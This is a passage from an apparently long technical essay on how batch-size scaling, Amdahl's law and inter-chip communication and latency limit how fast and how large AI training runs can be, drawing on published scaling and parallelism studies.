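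−εg² + ½εh(g² + s²/B)ε

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. With the best choice of ε, the expected reduction in loss is

(g²/2h) / (1 + (s²/g²)/B)

A perfect gradient would reduce the loss by g²/(2h). The ratio s²/g² is called the noise scale, and a batch of that size reduces the loss by half as much. With many parameters the formula has the same form, and the noise scale is the total variance of the noise divided by the squared length of the gradient.

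If each step achieves less, the run needs proportionally more steps. Averaged over a run, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss is

S = Smin (1 + Bcrit/B)

where Smin is the number needed with an unlimited batch and Bcrit is the critical batch size. The amount of data processed, D, is the number of steps times the batch size, so

D = Dmin (1 + B/Bcrit), with Dmin = Bcrit × Smin

Saving steps therefore costs data, and with it compute, since each example takes the same arithmetic.

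| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of Bcrit | 11 | 1.1 |
| Bcrit | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times Bcrit | 1.1 | 11 |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of Bcrit to Bcrit cuts the number of training steps by a factor of 5.5 and uses 1.8 times as much data. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining steps by less than half and uses 5.5 times as much data.

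McCandlish and colleagues admit that the derivation makes many unfounded assumptions. For example, it considers only the next step, although the step that lowers the loss most now may not be best for the whole run. They therefore tested it on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and video games. They tuned the learning rate (ε above) separately for each batch size, and the formula fitted the trade-off between steps and data well in most cases. The noise scale, which the software can measure during a single run, predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten.

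### Amdahl's law in another form

The formula for steps becomes Amdahl's law under two assumptions: each processor handles one example per step, and a step takes the same time however many processors take part. N processors then train with a batch of N, and the running time is proportional to 1 + Bcrit/N. One processor would need a time proportional to 1 + Bcrit. Dividing the second by the first gives

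speedup = (1 + Bcrit) / (1 + Bcrit/N)

and dividing top and bottom by 1 + Bcrit gives

speedup = 1 / (σ + (1 − σ)/N), with σ = 1/(1 + Bcrit)

This is exactly Amdahl's formula, with a serial fraction of σ. If the critical batch size is 999 examples, the serial fraction is 0.1%, and no number of processors can make training more than 1,000 times as fast.

The objection that Amdahl's law applies to training is correct, at least for a run that aims at a fixed loss. In Amdahl's account, most of the processors sit idle during the serial part. But in training with a batch far above Bcrit, every processor stays busy while most of them compute gradients that add almost nothing to the average, so the machine's utilization would not reveal the waste.

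The serial fraction also depends on how much data each processor handles. If a chip can process 1,000 examples in the time of one step, Bcrit in the formula becomes Bcrit/1,000, because a single chip already benefits from a batch of 1,000. Assuming a constant time per step leaves out communication delay, but Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, considered the assumption realistic for a range of batch sizes on Google's large clusters of AI chips.

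### Three regimes in 168,160 training runs

Shallue and colleagues trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, dataset and training algorithm. For each batch size, they searched separately for the best learning rate and related settings, usually with 100 attempts, and counted the steps needed to reach a target error on new data.

The curves had the same shape in every case. At first, each doubling of the batch halved the number of steps, which Shallue and colleagues call perfect scaling. Returns then diminished, and each doubling cut the steps by less than half. Finally, larger batches saved no steps, which they call maximal data parallelism. *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training* (2020) reports the same pattern in networks with some connections removed, where diminishing returns set in no earlier than in complete networks.

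In McCandlish and colleagues' formula, increasing the batch size always reduces the number of training steps needed. But at ten times the critical batch size, further increases can reduce it by at most about 9%, which researchers could easily miss in an experiment.

The regimes began at very different batch sizes. Transformers could use larger batches than recurrent networks on the same text, and ResNet-50 could use much larger batches than VGG-11, an older image network. Adding momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, extended perfect scaling to larger batches but made no difference at small ones. The dataset usually mattered less than the network or the algorithm, and larger datasets did not consistently allow larger batches. Changing the training algorithm can therefore lower the serial fraction, so a limit measured for one algorithm may not hold for others.

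Shallue and colleagues also found no evidence that large batches necessarily produce worse networks, which researchers had long disputed. Large batches did better when every run had the same number of steps, because they processed more data, while small batches did better when every run had the same number of passes through the data, because they took more steps. Some large-batch runs did need extra measures against overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples at the expense of new ones.

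### Why the critical batch size is not a constant

The noise scale is the noise between examples divided by the squared gradient. As training approaches a minimum, the gradient shrinks but the gradients of individual examples still differ, so the ratio rises. McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more during a run. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the noise scale rose from about 2,000 images to 100,000 during the main part of training. A run that starts with small batches and enlarges them later can therefore use less data at the start without needing many more steps overall.

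The differences between tasks were larger still. The critical batch size was about 20 for a small network that compressed and reconstructed pictures of house numbers, and at least 10 million observations for agents that OpenAI trained to play the team game Dota 2. If each processor handled one example, the maximum speedup would be 21 in the first task and over 10 million in the second. One probable reason is that a complex game produces more varied situations, so each example gives a less accurate estimate of the average gradient.

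The limit also depends on which measure the trainer wants to improve. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) applied the formula to models that predict what users will do next. The critical batch size was about 570 when judged by loss, but only about a third of that when judged by whether the right item appeared near the top of a ranking. A company that cares about ranking but chooses its batch size based on loss could therefore waste compute.

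### Kaplan's forecast of almost constant training time

For language models, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the critical batch size as a power of the loss L:

Bcrit = 2 × 10^8 / L^4.76 tokens

This gives 1.1 million tokens at a loss of 3 nats and 7.4 million at 2 nats. So a better model can use a larger batch, which matters for any argument that training must hit a serial limit as models improve.

Kaplan and colleagues combined this formula with their recipe for allocating compute and concluded that the best batch size grows as compute to the power 0.24, while the number of steps grows only as compute to the power 0.03. With a billion times as much compute, the model would be nearly 4 million times as large and the batches about 145 times as large, but the run would need less than twice as many steps. This is close to Gustafson's ideal case, where the job grows but its serial part hardly does.

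The forecast relied on Kaplan's recipe, which added very little text as models grew and was later overturned by the Chinchilla experiments. If we keep Kaplan's formula for the critical batch size but use the Chinchilla recipe for text, the number of training steps grows roughly as compute to the power 0.25. A millionfold increase in compute then needs about 30 times as many steps, compared with 1.5 times in the forecast.

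### Text or model size?

In Kaplan's experiments, loss fell both when models grew and when they trained on more text, so either could have raised the critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the two effects. They trained transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web pages, and counted the steps that each batch size needed to reach a target loss. Because learning-rate schedules normally require a fixed finishing time, which such a test does not have, the researchers kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the parameters, which smooths out the noise.

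When model size and training text increased together, an eightfold increase in parameters raised the critical batch size by a factor of about 2.7, according to the fitted formula. With the text held at 3.07 billion tokens, the same increase in parameters raised it by only about 20%. Training a 302-million-parameter model on more text raised the critical batch size about as much as increasing both. Making a model deeper instead of wider did not change these results, although extra layers also lengthen each step.

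This contradicts Kaplan's formula, by which a larger model trained on the same text should be able to use noticeably larger batches because it reaches a lower loss. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) support Zhang's finding in *Power Lines*. In hundreds of runs at the chip company Cerebras, covering 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter, they found that the critical batch size again depended on the amount of text, not the model's size. It followed a power law in loss only when they held the model size or the ratio of text to parameters fixed.

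They conclude that a small model trained on a lot of text can sometimes beat the compute-optimal choice when both time and compute matter, because its steps are quick and its critical batch size is large.

### How many steps a longer run needs

For the model with 302 million parameters, Zhang's results give a critical batch size of

B = 22.91 D^0.47

where B and D are both in tokens. The units are easy to get wrong, because Zhang and colleagues state other fits in sequences of 512 tokens. At 3.07 billion tokens of text, the formula gives about 660,000 tokens, or 1,290 sequences. Their separate fit for that amount of text gives about 1,020 sequences for a model of this size, which is close enough to confirm that the units are tokens.

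For a run on 10^12 tokens, the formula gives a batch of 10 million tokens and 100,000 steps. For 10^14 tokens, it gives a batch of 87 million tokens and 1.15 million steps. A hundred times as much text thus allows batches 8.7 times as large but requires 11.5 times as many steps. At ten seconds per step, the serial steps would take 12 days in the shorter run and 133 days in the longer one.

The number of steps grows much more slowly with compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla recipe, it rises as compute to the power 0.26, almost the same exponent as Kaplan's formula for the critical batch size gives. The dispute over whether loss or text determines the critical batch size therefore barely matters when text and model size grow together. If the serial day in the imaginary training run with a 100-day deadline consists of gradient steps whose duration stays constant, the serial part fills the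 100 days only when the run uses about 50 million times as much compute. That limit is very far away unless the steps become slower.

These figures are extrapolations, since Zhang's 302-million-parameter model trained on at most about 25 billion tokens, 4,000 times fewer than 10^14. Zhang also defines the critical batch size more strictly than McCandlish, as the size at which a run needs 20% more steps than perfect scaling predicts. By McCandlish's formula, that is about a fifth of McCandlish's Bcrit. A laboratory willing to use two-thirds more data could therefore raise the batch size to Bcrit and cut the number of steps to about a third.

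Other training methods may allow larger batches than Zhang's formula predicts. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained models on 10.4 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million. The best loss varied by at most 0.004 nats across batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, changing the amount of training text by about 2% would have the same effect, which is well below Zhang's 20% threshold.

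### The batch of one and the crossing curves

In real training runs, the smallest batches do not use the least data, although McCandlish's formula implies that a batch of one example would. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on a fixed amount of text, adjusting weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, for each batch size. The loss was 2.579 with batches of 63 sequences, 2.563 with 252, and 2.891 with 8,064. They still found that the formula fitted well except at very small batches, where the losses differed little.

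Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, raise a stronger objection. Many laboratories now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the learning rate at the start, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. Zhou and colleagues trained five models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters and compared batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens during the constant phase. Small batches needed less data to reach a high loss, as the formula predicts, but large batches needed less data to reach a low loss.

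They conclude that the idea of a critical batch size does not hold for this schedule. They propose instead a minimum batch size, below which a run never reaches the target loss, and an optimal batch size, which reaches it with the least data. Both are larger when the target loss is lower. When they trained larger models with batches that grew from 2 million to 6 million tokens, the training loss stayed below that of a run with a constant batch size of 4 million tokens.

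The experiment does not show that the schedule is responsible, because Zhou and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.0006, for all their batch sizes, whereas the formula assumes the best rate for each. With a constant learning rate, random variation in small-batch updates keeps moving the parameters around, so the loss cannot settle below a certain level. A lower learning rate would reduce that level. McCandlish and colleagues also mostly used constant learning rates, but tuned them for each batch size. The result is still a useful warning against changing the batch size without adjusting the learning rate.

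Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a formula that avoids the batch of one. It splits the data term of the Chinchilla law into a term for batch size and a term for steps:

L = E + A/N^α + F/B^β + G/S^γ

N is the number of parameters, and E, A, F and G are constants. Even an infinite batch does not remove the last term if the number of steps is fixed, which is the serial limit again. With a fixed batch size, F/B^β remains however many steps are taken, which resembles Zhou's minimum batch size. The best way to divide a fixed amount of text between batch size and number of steps lies between these extremes and does not depend on model size.

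Schaipp fitted the formula to 246 existing results and found that the optimal batch size grows as the amount of text raised to the power 0.566. Testing only two batch sizes for each combination of model and amount of text gave nearly the same exponent with 28% of the runs. But on this dataset the fit put the loss floor E near zero, which cannot be right for language, so the formula is more trustworthy for batch size than for the effect of model size.

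Schaipp compares this exponent with others, including one derived from a formula by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The table shows what each exponent implies for a hundredfold increase in text.

| Source of the exponent | Which batch size | Exponent on text | Growth in batch size | Growth in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues | Optimal | 0.383 | 5.8 times | 17 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | Critical | 0.47 | 8.7 times | 11.5 times |
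| Schaipp | Optimal | 0.566 | 14 times | 7.4 times |
| DeepSeek | Optimal | 0.688 | 24 times | 4.2 times |

These rows do not all estimate the same quantity. The optimal batch size gives the lowest loss for a given amount of text, while the critical batch size depends on how much extra text a laboratory will use to save time. However, the three estimates of the optimal batch size conflict, and they differ by a factor of four in how many more steps a long run would need. In all three, the number of steps grows more slowly than the amount of text.

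### Larger batches on the same chips

Larger batches can save time by giving work to additional chips. In reinforcement learning, they can also save time without additional chips. The model first has to write answers to the training problems one token at a time, and the chips must read the model's parameters from memory for each token. If the model writes many answers at once, the chips can use each read for all of them. Computing the gradient from the finished answers doesn't speed up in this way, because that work already keeps the chips busy.

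According to Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent, a larger batch saves time only if it raises the number of answers processed per hour by a larger factor than it raises the number of answers needed to reach the target. For example, if a larger batch lets the system process 40% more answers per hour but requires 10% more answers, training takes 21% less time.

They tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on mathematics problems, with eight answers to each problem. They raised the learning rate as the square root of the batch size. From 64 to 1,024 problems per batch, the model improved about equally per answer, so batches of 1,024 needed only about a sixteenth as many updates as batches of 64. At 2,048 and 4,096 problems, the learning curves no longer matched. The best of the larger batches cut the time to reach the target by 29%.

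Adjusting the learning rate was essential. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch without adjusting it, the model needed 67% more answers and training became slower, even though the chips processed answers faster. The 29% saving is small compared with the speedups available from adding chips, and it comes from one model and one type of problem. Still, it means that some of the time a run spends waiting is due to poor use of the hardware, and a laboratory can recover that time without changing the serial chain of updates.

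### Repeated data favours smaller batches

All the estimates for language models above assume that there is enough text to use each passage only once. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, studied the case where there is not, by training models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on the same billion tokens. Min chose the best learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size.

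For all three models, the loss on new text was lowest with batches of about 64 sequences, or 262,000 tokens. For the largest model, it was 2.977 nats with 64 sequences and 3.124 with 512. Formulas based on a single pass through the data would have given a batch size about three to five times as large as the best one. With 512 sequences, the model eventually fitted its training text better than with 64 but predicted new text worse. Min suggests that the noise in small batches helps prevent overfitting.

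Min's result is a harder problem for parallel training than a critical batch size, beyond which a laboratory can still reach the same loss by training on more data. In Min's experiments, training with the larger batch never reached the loss of the smaller one, however many passes it made over the data. This is in some tension with the finding by Shallue and colleagues that large batches need not reduce quality, although they also saw large batches benefit more from measures against overfitting.

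Such measures narrowed the gap in Min's experiments too. Rearranging the documents into new sequences on every pass and changing how the model stores its tokens reduced the difference between batches of 64 and 512 sequences from 0.147 to 0.084 nats. For the two smaller models, the best batch size rose to 128 sequences. Min also tried other ideas, including adding noise to the gradients of large batches, but none gave consistent improvements.

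Small batches can make a run impractically long. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of unique text, could need more than 20 years of sequential training to get close to its best loss. The extrapolation starts from results on at most 3 billion unique tokens, a factor of more than 3,000 smaller, so the figure itself deserves little confidence. Min found that larger batches were better when the deadline was short, because they got through more text in the time available. When the deadline was longer, a smaller batch on fewer GPUs could reach a lower loss in the same time than a larger batch on more GPUs. A laboratory that has run out of new text may therefore gain less from a bigger cluster than the single-pass formulas predict.

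## Communication and delay in very large training runs

The number of gradient steps grows slowly as runs get larger, but the duration of each step depends on the machine. The estimate of 133 days for 1.15 million steps assumed ten seconds per step. To meet a deadline, a laboratory has to shorten each step by spreading it over more chips, which have to exchange data before the step can finish. The data they exchange depends on how engineers divide the work.

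### Four ways to divide a step

In data parallelism, each chip holds a copy of the whole model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The chips then pool their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculate that each chip must receive about two numbers per parameter in every step, or about 14 billion numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters, however many chips take part. If the batch stays the same, doubling the number of chips halves each chip's arithmetic but not this traffic, so as chips are added, communication eventually takes longer than the arithmetic.

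Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so many laboratories use fully sharded data parallelism. Each chip stores only a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest from other chips shortly before it needs them.

Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer among several chips. Each chip multiplies by its own piece, and the chips add up their partial results before the next layer can start. Because the chips must communicate in every layer, engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server, where very fast links typically connect eight GPUs.

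Pipeline parallelism divides the layers. The first group of chips holds the first few layers and passes its output to the group holding the next few. Little data has to move, but the later groups have nothing to do until the first output reaches them. Engineers therefore cut the batch into microbatches, so that different groups can work on different microbatches at the same time. With p groups and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is

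(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With eight groups, the chips are idle 47% of the time if there are eight microbatches and 10% if there are 64. A newer schedule fills these gaps with the part of the gradient calculation that no other group is waiting for, which removes the idle time if there are about twice as many microbatches as groups. But no schedule shortens the path of a single microbatch, which still goes through every layer in turn.

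Expert parallelism applies only to sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects which of them process each token. Different chips hold different experts, so each token's list of numbers travels to the chip that holds the selected expert.

| Kind | What it divides | What the chips send | Total traffic per step |
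|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch | Gradients | Grows in proportion to the number of copies |
| Tensor | The matrices in each layer | Partial results, in every layer | Grows as the square root of the number of pieces |
| Pipeline | The layers | Outputs at the boundaries between groups | Grows in proportion to the number of groups |
| Expert | The experts in each layer | Each token's numbers | Levels off |

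Combining methods of parallelism creates less traffic than relying on one. For a dense model (one without experts), Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that tensor parallelism should grow as the square root of the number of chips, and data and pipeline parallelism as the fourth root. A cluster with 10,000 times as many chips would cut its matrices into 100 times as many pieces and use ten times as many copies of the model and groups of layers. The square-root growth of tensor parallelism requires cutting the matrices along both dimensions, which is worthwhile only on large clusters.

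### Bandwidth and latency

Low bandwidth or high latency in the links can slow a step down. Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second, and latency is the delay before even the smallest message arrives.

When bandwidth is the limit, adding chips increases total throughput without a ceiling, because each chip adds its own links. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilization then typically falls as the number of chips to the power −1/3 or −1/4, so ten times as many chips would do only about 4.6 to 5.6 times as much work per second.

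When latency is the limit, every operation already takes the shortest time it can, so adding chips gives no further speedup. This is the strict form of the ceiling in Amdahl's law. Utilization then falls in inverse proportion to the number of chips.

Latency hardly matters yet in large training runs, because the multiplications take much longer than the delays. A message between servers takes about one microsecond, and adding up partial results across the eight GPUs of a server takes about ten. On an A100, an NVIDIA GPU released in 2020, even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds. In 2024, a typical multiplication in the training of a large language model took 1 to 10 milliseconds, at least 200 times as long as the tiny one.

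### Végh's forecast

The Hungarian computer scientist János Végh argued that communication would keep neural networks small. Végh (2019), in *How Amdahl’s Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks*, counts everything except useful parallel arithmetic as serial, including communication, synchronization and waiting. Dividing Amdahl's speedup by the number of processors N gives the efficiency of the machine:

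efficiency = 1 / (1 + σ(N − 1))

where σ is the serial fraction. Even a tiny σ is ruinous on a large machine. If it is one in 100,000, a million processors are only 9% efficient.

To estimate σ, Végh compared supercomputers' performance on two standard tests. One solves a large system of equations and requires little communication between processors. The other is closer to everyday scientific work and requires frequent communication, and the machines reach a far smaller share of their peak speed on it. He reasoned that artificial neurons exchange data intensively, so AI programs should perform more like the second test's workload, with an efficiency of about 1%.

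Végh (2020), in *Which scaling rule applies to large Artificial Neural Networks*, concluded that current technology limits such networks to "just above the 'toy' level". A later paper, *On the Role of Speed in Technological and Biological Information Transfer*, repeats the claim for deep learning.

Much of Végh's evidence came from brain simulations. Two simulators, one on a conventional supercomputer and the other on purpose-built hardware, stalled at about 80,000 neurons, thousands of times fewer than their designers had hoped for. But these simulators update their neurons on a timetable of one-millisecond steps to imitate biology, and Végh blamed much of the shortfall on this timetable, which language models don't have. He also cited a 2016 finding by Keuper and Pfreundt that neural network training stopped getting faster after a few dozen servers. That experiment concerned strong scaling,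 in which the job stays the same as servers are added.

Végh also rejected Gustafson's law, in part because the formula has no term for communication, which can grow with the machine. That objection is sound, but he also alleged an arithmetic error that isn't there. Gustafson's formula uses the time a single processor would need for the same work, which doesn't include the time other processors spend idle. Végh adds the idle time of the N − 1 processors that wait while one does the serial part. This makes the speedup exactly N, from which he concludes that the law assumes a machine without losses.

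Végh's most specific argument is that wider networks would be less efficient. If each of m neurons in one layer sends its output to each of m neurons in the next, there are m² messages. He assumed that these messages queue for a single shared connection and that the arithmetic grows only in proportion to m.

This argument miscounts both the arithmetic and the messages. Each of the m receiving neurons multiplies m inputs by m parameters, so the layer needs m² multiplications. The messages number far fewer than m², because one chip holds thousands of neurons and needs each of the m outputs only once. Widening a layer therefore gives a chip more arithmetic for each number it receives. Training clusters also have many links working at once, and a chip can often send one result while computing the next. Communication that overlaps with arithmetic does not lengthen the step, so it does not belong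 in the serial fraction.

### Utilization on thousands of chips

Later training runs allow a direct test of the 1% forecast. Five months after Végh's first paper, *Megatron-LM* (2019) described software for splitting language models across GPUs. On 512 GPUs, a model with 8.3 billion parameters reached 74% of the speed that perfect scaling from a single GPU would give. That single GPU ran at 30% of its peak speed, so the whole machine ran at about 22% of peak.

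*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports 163 trillion operations per second per GPU, about 52% of peak, for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s. As the model and the cluster grew together, total speed rose faster than the number of GPUs because larger matrices kept each GPU busier. *MegaScale* (2024), from ByteDance and Peking University, reports 55.2% of peak for a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs.

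Under Végh's formula, the 2019 efficiency of 22% on 512 GPUs implies a serial fraction of 0.69%. If that fraction had stayed the same, 12,288 GPUs would have been 1.2% efficient, very close to his forecast. But the 55.2% efficiency achieved on 12,288 GPUs implies a serial fraction of only 0.0066%, about a hundred times smaller. The formula fits each machine separately because a serial fraction can be calculated from any measured efficiency. It failed as a forecast because the serial fraction is not a fixed property of neural networks but shrank as models grew and engineers found better ways to divide them.

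Some newer figures are much lower. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) compared the utilization reported by training software with readings from counters inside the GPUs, and found that the software sometimes overstated the number of operations. In one group of jobs, it inflated the count about threefold, and the corrected utilization was 18%. For sparse models of another design, the software reported 24.5% when the counters showed 15.6%. After a correction, it reported about 18% for similar runs on 1,536 GPUs, in line with the counters.

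So a published utilization figure deserves some caution, especially for an unusual architecture. Low utilization also has causes other than communication, such as restarts and the small matrices in sparse models. Still, all of these figures for large models are at least fifteen times Végh's 1%.

### What communication costs in practice

Végh was right that communication can leave chips idle. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, using up to 2,048 H100s, the generation of NVIDIA GPU after the A100.

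The first experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters to test weak scaling, in which the work per GPU stays the same as GPUs are added. Each GPU processed two sequences of 4,096 tokens. Up to 128 GPUs, the chips could fetch parameters and send gradients while they computed. Beyond that, the exchanges took longer than the arithmetic. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, the speed of each GPU fell by 37%, so 16 times as many GPUs processed text only about ten times as fast. Each GPU's power consumption fell by just 6%, so each token took about 50% more energy.

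Much of this loss came from using fully sharded data parallelism alone. In the largest experiments, adding tensor parallelism raised the speed by 53%, which would make up for nearly all of the 37% fall. Tensor parallelism helps because each exchange of parameters and gradients then involves fewer GPUs. Its benefit is limited because it needs exchanges of its own, which become slow once a layer is spread over more than one server.

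Weak scaling figures also leave out a loss in training efficiency. With two sequences per GPU, 2,048 GPUs process a batch of 16.8 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch size of about 10 million tokens for a trillion-token run, so some of the text in the larger batch contributes little to training.

In the strong-scaling test, Fernandez and colleagues kept the batch at 32 sequences and increased the number of GPUs from 16 to 256. Utilization fell from 40% to less than 15%, so using 16 times as many GPUs made training less than six times as fast. Végh described this kind of decline, but a batch of 32 sequences is only 131,000 tokens, whereas large runs use batches of millions. In further tests at 512 to 2,048 GPUs, utilization still fell by more than 30%.

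Faster chips can make the communication problem worse. Utilization was 60% on A100s and 41% on H100s, using the best division of work for each chip. The H100 does arithmetic more than three times as fast as the A100, but its memory and its links within a server are only about 50% faster. The H100 still did at least twice as much work as the A100 in the same time.

### How large a three-month run could be

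Ege Erdil, who had answered the objection from Amdahl's law under "Hyperbolic takeoff", later tried to calculate the limits with David Schneider-Joseph. They model a network as a stack of L blocks, each with two matrix multiplications. They leave out attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, and assume that chips never fail. Both simplifications make the results optimistic. They set the amount of training text by the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

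The latency limit takes only a few lines. In each gradient step, the data must pass through two multiplications per block on the way forward and two on the way back, or 4L in sequence. Let t be the shortest possible time for one of them, including communication. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so with a batch of b tokens it needs 20N/b steps. The run must therefore last at least

(20N/b) × 4Lt = 80NLt/b

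Setting this equal to the available time T gives the largest possible model:

N = bT/(80Lt)

Training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks, a minimum of nine microseconds per matrix multiplication and a deadline of three months. Under these assumptions, the largest model that can be trained has about 440 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Its training run consists of 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds each, and adding chips would not fit more steps into the three months.

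A laboratory would have to leave many of its chips idle to approach this limit. Keeping them busy requires a slower pipeline schedule, which reduces the limit by a factor of nine, to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

Bandwidth becomes a problem much earlier. If a server holds a d-by-d piece of a matrix, its arithmetic per token is proportional to d², but the data it exchanges per token is proportional to d. Cutting the matrix into smaller pieces therefore reduces the arithmetic faster than the traffic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that for a server with eight H100s, d must be at least about 26,000 to keep traffic from becoming the bottleneck. The server must also process about 600 tokens at a time, or reading from its own memory will slow it down.

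These minimum sizes determine how many servers a run can keep busy. With the same batch and number of blocks, the largest three-month run at good utilization is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. For A100s the limit is higher, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because the newer server does arithmetic about three times as fast but has only twice the network bandwidth.

They also wrote a fuller simulation that searched for the fastest way to divide each run. In the simulation, runs on H100s reached the limit at 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10^28 for sparse ones. The limit is the point where utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. Larger runs are still possible, at a growing cost per operation, until latency rules them out.

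In late 2024, the largest training runs used about 10^26 FLOP and were growing about 4.2-fold a year. If that rate has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 use roughly 10^27 FLOP, and a run of 10^28 FLOP is about a year away. These figures are extrapolations. Cost may well stop the growth before latency does, since renting H100s for a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 prices.

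### Which assumptions move the limits

Both limits are proportional to the square of b/L, the batch size divided by the number of blocks. Doubling the batch size or halving the number of blocks therefore allows four times the compute. The latency limit is also proportional to the square of T/t, so a lab willing to wait six months instead of three could train with four times as much compute.

The table shows how changing one assumption at a time, or two together, affects the simulated limit for dense models on H100s.

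| Assumption | Compute at which utilization starts to fall (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 × 10^28 |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10^29 |
| Links between servers as fast as those within a server | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements to the hardware | 5 × 10^31 |
| Batch size grows as compute to the power 0.33 | 3 × 10^33 |

Lower latency alone raises the limit fivefold and faster links alone raise it twentyfold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this combination perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

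The last row, on how batch size scales, matters more than any of the hardware rows. In the baseline, batch size grows as compute to the power 1/6, an exponent derived from a conjecture that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss. The alternative exponent, 0.33, comes from DeepSeek's formula, and the paper describes it as rather optimistic too.

Zhang and colleagues measured an exponent in between, about 0.24 when text and model size grow together. Substituting it into the closed-form limits, and letting the number of blocks grow as well, raises the point where good utilization ends from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and the absolute limit from 2 × 10^31 to about 2 × 10^33. Disagreement over one exponent, which researchers have measured only in fairly small runs, thus changes the absolute limit by a factor of about a hundred, so the calculation is much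 better for identifying what the limit depends on than for estimating its value.

Wider and shallower models would also help, because they turn sequential work into parallel work. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had to infer how depth grows with model size from the Chinchilla experiments, where the number of layers rose as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. That trend reflects what the builders chose and does not prove that so many layers were necessary. Little research existed on how much performance a shallower model loses. Some tasks need a minimum number of layers, as the retrieval experiment with stacked attention heads showed, so builders cannot keep reducing depth indefinitely.

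### The length of the serial chain

The longest chain of operations in a training run is roughly the number of gradient steps times the number of layers. Making both the model and its training text 100 times as large takes 10,000 times the compute. If the number of layers scales as model size to the power 0.27, it grows about 3.5-fold. The growth in steps depends on how much the batch size can increase.

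| Rule for batch size | Steps | Layers | Serial chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline | 21.5 times | 3.5 times | 75 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | 11.5 times | 3.5 times | 40 times |
| DeepSeek (compute to the power 0.33) | 4.9 times | 3.5 times | 17 times |

In the middle row, the serial chain grows 40-fold while the arithmetic grows 10,000-fold. The serial share of the work therefore falls to 1/250 of its previous value, as people who invoke Gustafson's law would expect. But the serial part still takes 40 times as long, which matters when training has to finish by a deadline.

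For now, communication delays set a minimum training time far below the length of the largest runs. At 3.6 milliseconds per step, a run with 100,000 steps and 100 blocks would take at least six minutes. A chain of sequential operations 40 times as long would take at least four hours, which is still negligible in a three-month run.

To finish the larger run in the same three months, the cluster must complete 11.5 times as many steps, each passing through 3.5 times as many layers. If the number of microbatches stays the same, each multiplication has to be about 40 times as fast. A multiplication that now takes 1 to 10 milliseconds would have to take 25 to 250 microseconds, and the low end of that range is uncomfortably close to the nine-microsecond minimum.

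### Exchanging data less often

Training runs can work around the bandwidth limit by synchronizing the copies of a model less often. Fernandez and colleagues list several methods that do this, including DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), which Douillard and colleagues proposed in 2023. In DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the groups combine their results and continue from the combined version. If the groups exchange data every 100 steps instead of every step, the traffic between them falls by about 99%, so slower links may be good enough.

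However, the copies' weights diverge between exchanges, and the combined model may learn less from each token than one whose chips synchronize at every step. Fernandez and colleagues argue that such methods need research, but did not test any. Within each group, chips that use tensor parallelism must still exchange partial results in every layer, and each gradient step must still wait for the previous one. DiLoCo can therefore relieve a shortage of bandwidth between groups, but it lowers the minimum running time set by the latency limit only if training in separate groups lets each copy take fewer steps.

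## Problems that must be solved in sequence

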